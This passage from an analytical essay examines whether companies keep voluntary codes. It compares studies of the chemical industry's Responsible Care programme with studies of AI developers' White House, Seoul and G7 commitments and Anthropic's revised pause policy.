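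California also counts against the idea that governments will regulate AI only after a disaster, because its legislators acted about ten months before the Hugging Face break-in. But they had authority over the companies, and they asked for much less than the Call for Control did. Chatham House's conjecture that rapid progress may need a crisis was about global rules, and the July 2026 crisis, if it was one, has so far produced no binding global rules.

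## Whether companies keep to the codes they sign

The companies that signed the Paris Declaration in November 2026 have had little time to keep or break it. When Canada joined, the law scholar Florian Martin-Bariteau predicted that such a text would never work without regulators. The best evidence on this comes from the American chemical industry, which adopted a voluntary code in 1989 and had to report its pollution plant by plant. Studies of AI developers are newer and mostly examine what companies publish about themselves.

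### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but each decided by how much. Companies graded their own progress each year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

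In 2000, King and Lenox tested whether the code had reduced pollution in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. American law required all chemical plants above a certain size to report their toxic emissions, so King and Lenox could compare members of the association with non-members. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of the firms were members.

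They first weighted each chemical by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then, for each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit, using the formula *E* = *a* + *b*₁*s* + *b*₂*s*², where *s* is the plant's size. A plant's score was the gap between its actual emissions and this estimate, so a big plant didn't score badly just for being big. A firm improved if its plants' scores fell from one year to the next.

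Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, this gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, partly because that method relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. So there was no sign that the code helped, and some weaker evidence that members did worse.

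Meanwhile, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Anyone who had looked only at members would probably have seen a large improvement and credited the code. The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still publishes figures that cover only members. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut their sulphur oxide emissions, relative to output, by 39% since 2017. Without figures for non-members, a reader can't tell how much of that cut is due to the code.

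King and Lenox offer two explanations more favourable to the programme. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The code may also have drawn attention to the firms outside it, which then cleaned up faster.

Responsible Care seems to have done better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that between 1988 and 2001 it prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the effect was less than a quarter as large, so its size is uncertain. One likely reason companies did better on safety than on pollution is that, in Barrett's terms, the safety measures paid for themselves, since an explosion destroys the owner's plant and injures its workers, while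 the neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution.

The code may also have protected its members from the effects of other firms' accidents. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one firm's accident did less harm to other chemical firms after the programme began. A company could enjoy this benefit without cutting its emissions.

### What outside certification added

In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 member plants to ask nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded, and only 17% of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by other companies in the industry. In 1998 the group repeated the survey, and only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

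Companies policed their own compliance with the code until 2005, when the association began requiring independent auditors to certify each member's management practices, with renewal every three years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions, on average. Li and colleagues found no significant effect on accidents, both in an earlier version of their study and in the published one, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*.

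The auditors were certifying how companies managed pollution, and a company can have an excellent procedure for setting targets and still set easy ones. I think this is the most likely explanation, though none of these studies tested it. Outside checking can still help. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which plants certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, cut their pollution more than other plants did.

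### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple a year later. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights from theft, share information about risks and help people recognise AI-generated images and sound. The White House did not set up a system to monitor whether they kept these promises.

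*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders try to make its model misbehave. Two of the researchers independently answered all 30 for each of the 16 companies, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their colleagues.

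The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The forum may have helped its members, but the members also include some of the largest and richest developers, which have more staff to write reports.

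Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92%. That average is inflated because half of them received the points despite making no models that produce images or sound. The other half still averaged 84%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is too high to match its scores for individual companies.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

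A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have kept its promise in private. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A developer also has good reason not to describe in detail how it guards its model weights. Even so, at least one company met each of the three tests on this subject, so companies can disclose something useful.

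The scores also can't show that the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they would have done that anyway to attract customers. King and Lenox had figures from before the code and from companies outside it, and Wang and colleagues had neither. Wang and colleagues' study is good evidence of how much the companies disclosed, but much weaker evidence of whether signing changed their behavior.

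### What the Seoul signatories published

The 16 companies that promised at Seoul to keep their models' risks below thresholds they set themselves also agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining those thresholds. The details were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to Freshfields. Four more companies joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with a published policy.

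The number of companies with published frameworks was still 12 in December 2025, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had missed the deadline for publishing one. Some of them may have frameworks that they have not made public, since the EU's code requires its signatories to send one to the AI Office, but an unpublished framework does not meet the commitment they made at Seoul.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices already found in the frameworks would have scored 54%.

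The Seoul text did not require most of what the reviewers looked for, so these low scores don't mean that the companies broke their promises. The reviewers work for SaferAI, which had helped develop the criteria, and a different group might have chosen less demanding ones. Anthropic scored 80% in one study and 34% in the other, which shows how much the results depend on the questions. Both studies also judged documents, and a company may do more or less than its documents promise.

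The review's most useful findings concern the central promise from Seoul. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure them. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who would make the final decision. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. If one of these companies released a dangerous model, an outsider might be unable to show that the company had crossed its own threshold.

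### The G7 code and its questionnaire

Officials from the G7 countries negotiated another code in 2023, under what they called the Hiroshima process. Its 11 commitments for developers of advanced AI cover subjects such as managing risks, security and reporting. Wang and colleagues point out that companies have not signed it as they signed the White House commitments, so at first nobody had a list of developers to hold to it.

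The OECD partly filled this gap in February 2025 with a voluntary questionnaire, in which developers describe how they apply the code. Twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Google and several Japanese companies, answered in the first round that spring. They explained how they identify risks, test and secure their models, and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them.

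This resembles Responsible Care before 2005, when companies assessed themselves. It is better in one respect, because outsiders can compare the answers and ask why one developer does something that another does not. But a company with a poor record can decline to answer.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's framework scored highest in the SaferAI review, and the company rewrote it two months later. Anthropic had promised to pause development of a model if adequate safeguards were not in place. Under the new policy, in force since 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported that month. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. It promised to publish safety plans and regular reports on risk.

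The old promise already had an exception. Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic had said it could lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without them, and calls this a relaxation of commitments. Stelling and colleagues had warned more broadly in December that standards could slip across the industry if developers judge their risks relative to their competitors.

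Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a single company, and Barrett's theory predicts it, since a pause puts the company that makes it at a disadvantage and protects everyone else. But a company with a comfortable lead gives up little by waiting, so a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, which is when the new condition removes it.

Studies of compliance can easily miss a weakened policy, because a company that changes its policy before doing something the old version prohibited is still in full compliance. Researchers therefore need to compare each version with the last. SaferAI's reviewers found frameworks that had become weaker, and they asked companies to publish a record of their changes and the reasons for them.

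### What seems to make companies comply

A measurable duty makes a breach easier to see. The evidence for this is fairly direct, since anyone could count the Seoul signatories that had not published a framework, while Wang and colleagues blamed vague wording for many of their disagreements over the White House commitments. But at least eight companies still missed the Seoul deadline. A precise duty may also make companies more likely to comply, but this is an inference, and not a very safe one if nothing happens to those that don't.

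Researchers have tested outside checking more thoroughly, with mixed results. It did not discernibly improve Responsible Care, but plants certified under ISO 14001 did better in some studies. For AI, I infer that an evaluator should test the model itself, since an auditor who reviews only a company's procedures may achieve as little as the Responsible Care checks introduced in 2005.

The case for penalties rests largely on a comparison of two industries. King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with the peer inspection of American nuclear plants, which was backed by a government regulator. The nuclear inspectors twice gave the regulator their assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. King and Lenox present the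 need for sanctions by "informed outsiders" as a hypothesis. They add that competition law often limits how far companies may punish one another, which is a reason to leave penalties to the state.

Under SB 53, California can now fine a large developer for violating its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law could make companies keep their promises, but it could also encourage them to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate. The EU's code leaves less room for this because it specifies much of what a framework must contain. It is too early to know whether either approach has changed what developers do.

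The evidence is weakest on whether companies keep their commitments better when the same rule binds their rivals. Anthropic cited competition when it weakened its promise, but nobody can observe whether it would have done so if its competitors had faced the same duty. It is still plausible that a shared rule helps, because this follows from Barrett's theory and because nuclear companies accepted strict inspection when they were barely competing with one another.

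Better evidence would require data like King and Lenox's. They could compare members with non-members only because the law required both to report their emissions. AI developers have no comparable duty to report how their models behave, and California does not publish the individual incident reports it receives.
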